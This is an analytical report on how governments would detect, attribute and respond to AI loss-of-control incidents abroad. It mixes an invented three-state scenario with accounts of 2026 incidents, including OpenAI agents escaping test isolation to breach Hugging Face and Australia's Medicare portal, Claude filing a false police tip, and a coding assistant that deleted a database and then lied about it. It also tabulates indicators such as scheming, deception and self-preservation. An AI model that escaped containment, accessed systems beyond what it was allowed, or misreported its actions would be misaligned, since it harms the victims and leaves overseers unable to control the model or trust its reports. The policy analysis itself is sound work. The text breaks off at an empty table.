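# How states would attribute and respond to an AI loss-of-control incident abroad

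## What an AI loss-of-control incident abroad is, and what a government has to decide

An AI loss-of-control incident is an event in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator intended and they fail to constrain it in time. If the system runs in one country and the harm falls in another, the incident becomes a matter between governments. The harmed country's government has to establish what happened, trace it to a source, judge whether anyone intended it, and decide how to respond. It may have to do this while already at odds with the apparent country of origin. Two incidents in 2026 made this a practical problem. Systems of the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in what Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) described as autonomous cyberattacks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's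 Medicare breach* (2026) recounts how another OpenAI system got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

### Models, weights and agents

An AI model consists largely of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training so that the model turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model as well as the original. A company that keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet can record what its customers do and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run and modify the model without restriction, according to the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda. The developer cannot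 turn off those copies and has no record of what they do.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools and networks. A model by itself only produces output, so a program usually gives it a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser and a command line. The model writes out the next action, the program carries it out and feeds the result back, and this repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Agents can also delegate work to other agents, and they do all this with "little to no human oversight", in the words of the Singapore glossary. Nobody writes the individual actions in advance, so an agent may break into a system without anyone having told it to. The location of the computer may not show where the person who set the goal lives, since that person could be on another continent.

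### How much control has to be lost

The American research institute RAND defines AI loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). Under this definition, oversight can fail even if the system is not cleverer than people and does not resist them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on a distinction between active loss of control, where the system's behaviour undermines human control, and passive loss of control, where people have stopped exercising meaningful oversight. RAND's definition can cover both.

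Other definitions are much stricter or much looser. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A bill introduced in 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes cases where an AI system merely behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover many ordinary bugs. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not require the loss to be permanent.

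Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared these and other definitions, found no consensus, and proposed degrees of loss of control instead. They rank events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard they are to interrupt). A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

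The wide definition is more useful for relations between states. A foreign ministry that reserved the term for near-irrecoverable cases would have no name for a lesser deviation that crosses a border, even though one that affects another country's payment system or power grid can start a serious dispute. The definition used here therefore keeps RAND's failure of oversight but sets no minimum level of harm. Loss of control in this sense is also no longer hypothetical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* still described it as a "hypothetical state", but *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), also from the institute, starts from agents that broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026.

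### Where it borders on bugs, crime and espionage

A faulty software update can stop a bank's computers, and it will keep producing the same fault until somebody repairs it. By contrast, a defect in an AI agent can become a problem of control because the agent may try another way round when it meets an obstacle. Stix and colleagues separate misalignment from "pure malfunctions" but expect that either could set off a loss of control. A better test than the cause is whether the people responsible could stop the system once it went wrong. Some cases are borderline, such as agents wiping company codebases, which RAND lists among the things that already go wrong in everyday use. This meets the definition because nobody intended the deletion and nobody stopped it in time, but the damage is over at once and stays inside one firm, so no foreign government has a reason to care.

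In cybercrime and state hacking, a person uses the AI system for their own goal, so control has not been lost. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) distinguishes such malicious use from a loss-of-control event, and notes that the AI safety framework of TC260, a Chinese standards committee, recognises both dangers. Beijing and Washington could therefore at least agree on the distinction. Applying it from inside a damaged network is harder, because an agent that has escaped its operator's control may break in using the same methods as one that a hacker directs. An incident can also involve both, as when a criminal's agent goes well beyond what the criminal asked for.

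Tests for when an incident deserves international attention do not settle who, if anyone, intended the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria and applies them to ten cases. The criteria include whether AI was a causal factor, whether the developer lost control, and whether containment requires international coordination. A case of state-sponsored espionage with AI assistance fell into the top category. None of the criteria covers intent. That is sensible for deciding whether to contact other governments, but it leaves open what to tell them.

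### The parties

The developer is the company or laboratory that trained the model or built the agent. The operator runs the agent, and may be the developer or a customer. The cloud provider owns the data centre and rents out computing power. It may know little about what its customers' programs do, but it can find out who pays for the machines and can switch them off.

The affected state is the one where the harm occurs. The state of origin is the one where the incident starts, or the home state of the company whose systems it starts on. These can be two different states if a company in one country rents machines in another. A rival third state may have secretly caused the incident, and others may exploit it.

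Private parties hold much of what the two governments need to know. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of officials and analysts who took part in RAND crisis exercises. They noted that the US government on its own could see little of an AI system's behaviour and would depend on the owners of the affected networks, and that most AI expertise is in companies. Notification and an incident channel are therefore important. Notification is a message from a developer or a state telling a government that an incident has happened. An incident channel is an agreed line between governments for reporting and discussing incidents.

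### An invented case: states A, B and C

Suppose that one weekday morning payment clearing stops in state A. Clearing is the step in which banks work out what they owe one another; without it, wages and transfers pile up unpaid. By the evening the government of A has these facts:

- AI agents sent the commands that halted the clearing system, and they are still sending them.
- The agents run in a data centre in state B.
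- A private firm built them.
- A and B are in the middle of a dispute.
- State C would gain from a quarrel between A and B.

Nobody in A's government knows what task the agents had, who gave it to them, or whether B's government had heard of them before that morning.

### Four explanations

These facts fit four different stories.

| Explanation | Meaning | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Harm by an AI system that nobody directed to cause it | The firm gave the agents a harmless task, and in pursuing it they reached A's clearing system |
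| Misuse | Harm by an AI system that a criminal, an insider or another private party directed | A customer or employee of the firm set the agents on the clearing system, perhaps to extort money |
| Sabotage | A third party secretly making someone else's AI system fail or do harm | Agents of C's intelligence service tampered with the firm's system so that A would blame B |
| Attack | Harm that a state deliberately inflicts on the affected state by means of an AI system | B's government ordered the halt and used the firm as cover |

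If C's government is the saboteur, then C has attacked A using machines that belong to someone else. The separate term is still useful as a reminder that the firm and state B are victims too, and that retaliating against B would give C what it wanted.

"Accident" also covers more here than it does in everyday use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides incidents into accidental ones, which arise from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them, and "adversarial" ones, in which an AI system itself works to undermine human control. Between states, both are accidents because no person or government directed the harm. The difference matters more to an engineer trying to shut the system down than to a diplomat drafting a protest to B. Someone may still be to blame for an accident. The firm may have been reckless, and B may have failed in due diligence,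 a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm from its territory to other states.

Which explanation is correct matters because the fitting responses conflict. Participants in the RAND exercises faced a cyberattack of unclear origin on the United States, and Smith and colleagues report that the preferred options were mutually exclusive. The participants thought an attack by China would be an act of war and call for military moves to forestall China elsewhere, while a rogue AI agent would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks.

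### Four decisions

A's government has to decide whether the incident is real, who is behind it, whether anyone meant it, and what to do.

To establish that an incident is real, a government has to confirm both the failure and AI's part in it. That can be slow even with the developer's help. The Australian agency that runs the Medicare portal confirmed the flaw five days after OpenAI emailed about it. A government can also prepare to use force before anyone has established whether the danger exists. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN story about a US military analyst who used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. This was not a loss-of-control incident, because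 people supervised the work throughout.

Attribution is the judgement of who or what caused an incident, from the machine to its operator to the state. In the invented case, A has identified a building and a type of firm, but has no grounds yet for naming a government.

Whether anyone intended the incident is a separate and newer question. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the Medicare breach raised, for the first time, the prospect of hostile actions by AI systems "without a political decision behind them". A may prove beyond doubt that the commands came from B and still know nothing about B's intentions. A could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident, because if governments come to expect accidents, a state that has ordered an attack can claim it was one.

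State A must also decide how to respond. It could ask State B for help, protest publicly, take a countermeasure, or use force. A countermeasure is a non-forcible act that would otherwise be unlawful, but that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer comply. A response that fits one explanation of the incident may cause escalation, a rise in the severity or scope of hostile measures between states, if a different explanation is true. Asking for help looks weak if B is attacking, while a countermeasure may end B's cooperation if B is itself searching for the fault. A could also wait, but the harm from waiting depends on what the agents do next.

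### When the system is still acting

The usual order is to investigate first and respond afterwards. Gruetzemacher lists the steps as detection, verification, response and recovery, which is close to the standard routine for computer security incidents. This order works well when the system has already stopped. The agent in the Medicare case had entered the portal in June, almost three months before OpenAI's email, and the company's review found no sign of continuing access, so a few days of checking gave the agent no extra time to do harm.

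In the invented case the agents are still active, and they may do more damage or copy themselves elsewhere while investigators work. Somani and colleagues warn that containment, meaning measures that stop an AI system from acting further or spreading, may fail if the system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Gruetzemacher adds that some incidents could unfold faster than people can make decisions, and concludes that the response should work even when detection and verification work poorly. For accidents without an adversarial system, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions prepared in advance and easy to reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. His framework rests on reasoning about catastrophes and has not been tested, but his point about speed also applies to smaller incidents.

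A can begin with steps that make sense under all four explanations. Participants in the RAND exercises called these "no-regret" options, and Smith and colleagues say they include strengthening defences around critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that may be compromised. A can do the first at home by cutting the clearing system's outside connections and moving what it can to backups. The second is harder because the data centre is in B. If B's officials or the cloud provider shut the machines down, the problem may be over that day. If they do not answer, A can stop the agents at their source only by accessing machines on B's territory without permission. On day one, B's government has no more reason to believe that A is only containing an accident than A has to believe that B did not order the incident.

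## Two incidents of 2026: Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI got into Australia's Medicare portal, and in July several hundred of the company's agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to enter either system. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in first. After Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, OpenAI searched its older records for other victims and found the Medicare access (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

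### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-July the New York-based company Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion into its data processing systems and suspected an AI agent acting on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its most capable models were responsible. One was already publicly available and the other was internal, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. OpenAI had been testing them in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet, but they found a way online.

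The hacking went on for days, and OpenAI became aware of it only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had found out, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. If the victim had been a foreign government's network, and that government had asked Washington for an explanation in the first few days, OpenAI would have had nothing to tell either government. An honest answer that nobody in the United States knew anything about it would have sounded just like a denial.

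A developer can run many copies of a model at once, so two models can become a large number of agents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had been communicating through an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. To someone monitoring the victim's network, hundreds of agents working on one target could easily look like an organised campaign run by people.

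Accounts of the agents' motive changed over the summer. PBS reported early on that the agents had a test to solve and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution. METR later judged that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored and cared less about stealing the answers. The difference mattered little to Hugging Face, but reaching METR's account took about a month and required evidence from inside OpenAI. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that it quoted almost none of the models' written reasoning, which METR's report did quote. That reasoning is the closest thing to testimony about the agents' motive, and it is stored on the developer's computers. A foreign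 investigator would see it only if the developer agreed to share it or a court ordered the developer to do so.

The damage disclosed so far is limited. Hugging Face said the intruder reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets", and it found no evidence of changes to its public models, Scientific American reported. The company was still checking whether the break-in had affected partner or customer data. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The case is good evidence about detection and tracing but provides little about diplomacy, because the two companies, the FBI and the state that sued are all American.

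### How the Medicare access came to light

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It publishes aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, which researchers often use. On 23 November 2026 the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Most of the dates in the table come from Information Age's chronology of these messages. The date when Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, comes from the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The date of the technical briefing comes from an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *OpenAI's breach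 of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

| Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 am | An OpenAI agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in their daily sweep of the inbox |
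| 14 September | They begin to check whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have heard by now |
| 22 September | Officials hold a technical briefing with OpenAI |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public |

Published reports disagree about the first of these dates. Albanese gave 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That fits the documents, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra was still 18 June in California. The Associated Press story gives 18 July, which is probably an error, since OpenAI also puts the access in June.

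Ninety-seven days passed between the access and the announcement. For up to 54 of them, nobody in Australia or at OpenAI seems to have known about the access. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. The news took another nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office and five more to reach the public. A law requiring developers to report immediately could have saved about a month, but it would not have shortened the period before OpenAI found out.

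Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had stayed silent for a month because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had since learned that it is better to tell people early with partial information, in testimony covered by Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Despite the wait, the first message was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, but in its public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as Gibson reported. Anyone in Canberra who had judged the incident harmless because of the email would have had to reassess it.

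The form of the notice partly explains the nine days that passed on the Australian side. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" in an email to an inbox for the public to report weaknesses in the agency's systems. Staff checked that inbox once a day and treated the email like any other such tip, by verifying whether the flaw existed, and a weekend fell in between. OpenAI had better routes available. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month while acting as prime minister, and said afterwards that Altman had not mentioned the incident, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny.

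Even so, the case probably came to light only because of the email. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without it. Albanese wanted the inquiry to establish why Australia's security agencies had missed the breach.

### What the agent was after, and what remained in dispute

OpenAI says that, as part of internal training and evaluation, it had asked the model how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental, not meant for release, and lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It had trouble finding the figures, and tried and failed to access non-public data held by the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare portal, still looking for the figures, and reached non-public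 technical system information and source code.

The target is weak evidence that no government was behind the access. An intelligence service has little use for prescription statistics, but it might enter through an unimportant website to reach a more interesting one. OpenAI's explanation is persuasive because the company can connect the access to a particular task in its own records, which nobody in Australia could have done.

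The Medicare portal was one of several systems. OpenAI's apology also covers the following:

- The New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, whose public mapping tool returned internal configuration and logs as well as public figures.
- The Victorian Department of Health, where agents retrieved aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible.
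- The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agents obtained only data that appears to have been public.

OpenAI says its models reached no individual records at any of them. It told Victoria on 10 September, New South Wales on 18 September, and the institute only on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. The company said the institute's case had not met its threshold for disclosure, but it did not publish the threshold. By the October hearing, Information Age had reported that at least five Australian government websites were involved. OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of its records.

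Outsiders could see some of this activity. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that groups of agents it linked to OpenAI had probed the institute and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI said that much of this overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Transluce also found rudimentary hacking attempts by AI agents against a US Education Department website and Canada's national library and archive. Bot Mutiny reports that officials in both countries saw no sign of a compromise. It is still unclear whether the Medicare access was part of the same activity.

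There was also disagreement about whether "hack" was the right word. The Record, a cyber security news site, compared archived versions of the Medicare portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened it to guests, so the agent may have done little more than the site allowed. Bot Mutiny reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of the British government's cyber security centre, thought it too early to say whether the word applied. But The Record published its analysis before OpenAI's fuller statement, so it did not cover the credentials and source code that OpenAI then said the model had reached. Albanese and OpenAI also described what the agent left behind differently. Albanese spoke of data written to a government database and OpenAI of files, which The Record suggested might be chart images that the portal produces for every visitor.

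Such details can decide how serious a complaint between states is. A government that protests about a break-in and then learns that its own website had let visitors in will find it harder to protest next time. As of early October, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's logs, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

### Why Australia treated it as an accident

Ministers used the language of an attack, and headlines such as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) repeated it. A government press release in November described a "rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" official websites. But ministers were clear that the agent's actions were unintended. Marles compared the data to something behind a fence that was not particularly high. He said the agent had climbed over it, and "the point is it was unintended". This concerned him because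 the agent had done something nobody had asked it to do. He described the information as "not particularly sensitive", and the government had since made it public.

The government relied heavily on OpenAI for this judgement. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing on 22 September, twelve days after the email and two days before the Prime Minister spoke. The briefing still left gaps. Albanese said he assumed there were commercial reasons for the agent looking into spending on particular medicines, but a few days later OpenAI described a training exercise. His guess did no harm, because everybody already believed the access was a company's mistake. In a dispute with an unfriendly state, a prime minister who did not know why a foreign AI agent was reading health records might well have guessed something worse.

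Australia's reading was still reasonable. OpenAI had come forward unprompted and handed over the vulnerability its agent had found, which a hostile operator would have kept. There was also a recent public record of its agents doing similar things at Hugging Face. Someone inside the company could still have directed the agent, but there is no evidence that anyone did.

### What Australia did

Albanese spoke to Altman by telephone while both were in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. He expressed Australia's "extreme concern" and told Altman that the notice had come far too late and in an unacceptable way. He then made the matter public. On the same day, Altman was among the heads of AI companies who asked the United Nations to regulate AI. The Australian government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems, set up a taskforce and referred the incident to parliament's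 committee on AI. It also ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

These steps were aimed at a company and at Australia's own agencies, but the dispute also affected Australia's relations with the United States. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported closer scrutiny of technology ties between the two countries and of approvals for new data centres.

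Albanese at first said that the inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could bring criminal charges. By November, the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). When a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the laws he was now proposing, Albanese did not directly answer.

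Prosecuting OpenAI would be difficult because nobody there decided to enter the portal. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government is considering, among other options, a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would have to prove poor precautions but not intent. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that the people in charge should be criminally liable, because fines hardly affect companies this rich.

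The proposals come from a rapid review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) with other agencies, including Services Australia and the Signals Directorate. The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November and published them without the findings, which are now available in PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The reviewers called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but its cooperation since then constructive.

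The reviewers' criticism of the government is more useful to other countries. They found that Australia had well-tested procedures for malicious cyber activity, but that these were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure whether it was new, so nobody considered its wider policy and strategic implications early on. The technical staff followed their procedures and established that a flaw existed, but the procedures gave them no reason to consider what it meant that a foreign company's AI system had found and used the flaw. The findings should be treated with some caution because Services Australia helped to review an incident it had handled itself, although the review did criticise the government.

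The reviewers recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time, including misbehaviour that is not a cyber incident. They also recommended that it explore legal protection for developers who report near misses, modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with the information companies give them about cyber incidents. These measures are in tension with the proposed offence, since a company that fears prosecution has a reason to consult its lawyers before reporting anything. The reviewers wanted both cooperation and "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct". A bill is due in parliament in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The government is also considering requiring AI companies to maintain security controls, manage serious risks and give independent evaluators access. OpenAI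 and its competitor Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

### Anthropic's disclosure in October

At that hearing, Anthropic said that it knew of no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. Three days later, it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which reported that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the submission,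 a delay that the police called "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, 2026). Because two leading developers took weeks or months to detect and report such incidents, the delay in the Medicare case looks less like one company's lapse.

### A friendly state and a developer that owned up

The Medicare case differs from the hypothetical one in which agents in state B halt state A's payment system. Australia and the United States are allies. The developer identified itself, described the task it had given the agent, and apologised. The agent had stopped months earlier and had taken mostly statistics. Australia never had to trace the access to its source, consider the possibility of sabotage by a third country, or choose a response while the harm was still growing. Its calm response is therefore poor evidence of how a government would behave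 if it had to do those things with a rival.

If the same access had come from a Chinese laboratory and nobody had sent an email, Services Australia would quite possibly have noticed nothing. If its staff had found traces later, they would have had a record of a foreign machine going through a government health system at four in the morning, with no innocent explanation. A Chinese company might also have sent an email, but ministers would have had less reason to believe it and fewer ways to check it than with a cooperative American firm, which could brief them and whose chief executive they could telephone.

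The known cases are also a selected group. They came to light because a victim noticed, because a developer searched its own records at great expense, or because a lab such as Transluce happened to be watching. A developer that does not search will have nothing to report, and one that operates under a secretive government may not be free to report what it finds. The number of undiscovered incidents cannot be estimated from the 2026 cases.

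The two incidents suggest how slow the process can be even when almost everything favours it. Australia took twelve days from receiving a truthful but incomplete notice to become confident about what the agent had been doing. Some of the delays would be shorter in a graver case. People would notice a stopped payment system within the hour, and no official would leave it for the daily inbox check. Investigators would still need the developer's records to explain what the agents were trying to do, and in the Hugging Face incident the developer took days to notice that the agents were its own.

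## How a government would find out

People in government were rarely the first to notice the incidents of 2026. Hugging Face's staff saw the intrusion into their own systems, and OpenAI found the Medicare access in its records. Outside researchers uncovered two more cases, in which OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki and the software registry RubyGems. Nothing published suggests that any government found one of these incidents by watching its own networks. Who informs a government matters as well as how soon, because a developer can explain what its agent was doing, and a government with only a strange log entry would lack that explanation.

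### What the affected state can see at home

A government's security staff can watch the connections, logins and data transfers on its own networks. If an alarm goes off, they may see an agent within seconds of its arrival. They can see addresses and commands, but not the task behind them. Their alarms detect known kinds of malicious activity, so an agent that reads a public website very thoroughly, as in the Medicare case, may not set one off. Staff also can't see past the border, where the trail usually leads to a rented machine in someone else's data centre.

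Even the United States, home to many of the leading developers, is short of this capacity. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the federal government still needed to get better at detecting and analysing emerging AI risks (CNAS 2025). Poorer states have less capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology expects deceptive behaviour by AI systems to go unnoticed for longer where there is little technical auditing or continuous evaluation.

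A victim firm knows its own systems better than any ministry and can tell which accounts and files an intruder touched. Hugging Face was paying attention, but other victims may not be. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Anyone who opened the site's list of changes could have seen them. A firm that does notice may tell only its insurer and the local police, especially if it fears for its reputation. If its headquarters are abroad, the government of the country where the damage occurred may be the last to hear.

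### What people elsewhere would have to pass on

The developer's logs hold the most complete account, including the agent's task, its written reasoning and the other systems it visited, but they are useful only if somebody searches them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident. Its staff then judge the severity, investigate, and consider whether any law requires them to report the incident and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". Telling a foreign government that an agent has entered its network would often count as this other outreach, so the company would decide whether to do it. If the company refuses to share its logs, a foreign court usually needs help from the company's home state to enforce an order for them.

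The cloud provider can see the customer's identity, how heavily the machines are running and roughly how much data they send. It is unlikely to raise the alarm itself, but it could answer a question within hours. A foreign police force would usually have to request the evidence through mutual legal assistance, a state-to-state procedure that often takes months. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments improve the tracking of computing resources. That would help the state where the data centre is, but it would help the affected state only if the two governments are willing to talk to each other.

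Intelligence services might intercept a conversation between the developer's staff and the developer's government. They could then learn what that government knew, which none of the other routes is likely to show. How quickly they learn it depends on whether they already had access to the right people or networks. An ally may also find out before the developer does, as the FBI did in the Hugging Face case. But an ally often shares its conclusion and withholds the evidence to protect its source, and a government cannot easily confront a rival with evidence it has not seen.

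Whistleblowers can reveal that a company is withholding information. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known of the wiki incident for weeks. An employee could in principle have told Germany the day the leadership learned of it. But OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. Legal protection for whistleblowers generally covers reports to domestic authorities, and someone who contacted a rival state's embassy would risk being treated as a spy.

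Public reports by journalists, researchers and users cross borders freely but tend to be late. The RubyGems researchers published in September 2026 about events in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. They said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A foreign ministry could not have determined from these two statements which account was right.

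Collections of press reports do not solve this problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), consists of an AI-written summary of a news article and an AI-written judgement that the event counts as an incident. The entry helps officials find the story but gives them no second source for it.

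### Warning signs

A government might also look for signs that a system is slipping out of control before it does damage. The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed a method that American intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to anticipate events such as missile launches. Analysts first list developments that would point to a threat (indicators), then look for evidence that these are happening (indications). After closed meetings with AI companies and researchers in 2025, the institute proposed seven indicators. It describes how several might show up, and the last column of the table follows from where the relevant data are kept.

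| Indicator | Meaning | Possible sign | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to comply | Missing or inconsistent written reasoning | Developer |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people, or working with other AI systems, to get round controls | Persuasive messages aimed at an operator | Developer, people targeted |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs by misstatement or omission | Different answers in tests and in real use | Developer |
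| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | A disabled shutdown script | Operator |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Seeking access, data or helpers beyond its limits | Unexpected connections, permission requests or data transfers | Operator, victim |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake | Meeting the stated objective by harmful means | Operator, users |
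| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing its trained restraint | Unlogged changes to the model | Developer |

An affected state could expect to see unauthorised resource acquisition for itself, but only once the system had arrived. For the other six, it depends largely on the developer or operator, who may in turn be relying on the system's own account. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told its operator that the deletion could not be reversed. A firm that passed such an agent's account on to a foreign government would unintentionally mislead it.

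The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, signs appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 includes widespread incidents with measurable harm or strategic concealment, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work. When the institute published the scale in February 2026, it declined to say which level applied. The incidents of that summer fit the scale badly because they began in tests and internal training, which suggests Level 1, yet the agents reached other organisations' systems. The institute has good evidence that all seven behaviours occur, but it has not shown that they appear early enough before an incident for anyone to act. It cautions that by Level 4 a system may already be in wide use, and that at the highest levels people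 may have too little time to contain the problem once they notice it.

Somani and colleagues find gaps in detection even among developers. Experts do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs are best. Detection relies on tests before release and the developer's own monitoring afterwards, with few independent checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

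The developer of an open-weight model has no record of what downloaded copies do, so it cannot send the kind of email that OpenAI sent to Australia. The affected state would have to rely on the victim, the cloud provider and intelligence. If the agent runs on privately owned machines, there is no cloud provider to ask.

### Who must report to whom

Several laws now require developers to report some incidents. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had such a requirement for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California followed that September with SB 53, its frontier AI transparency law.

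| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Latest deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
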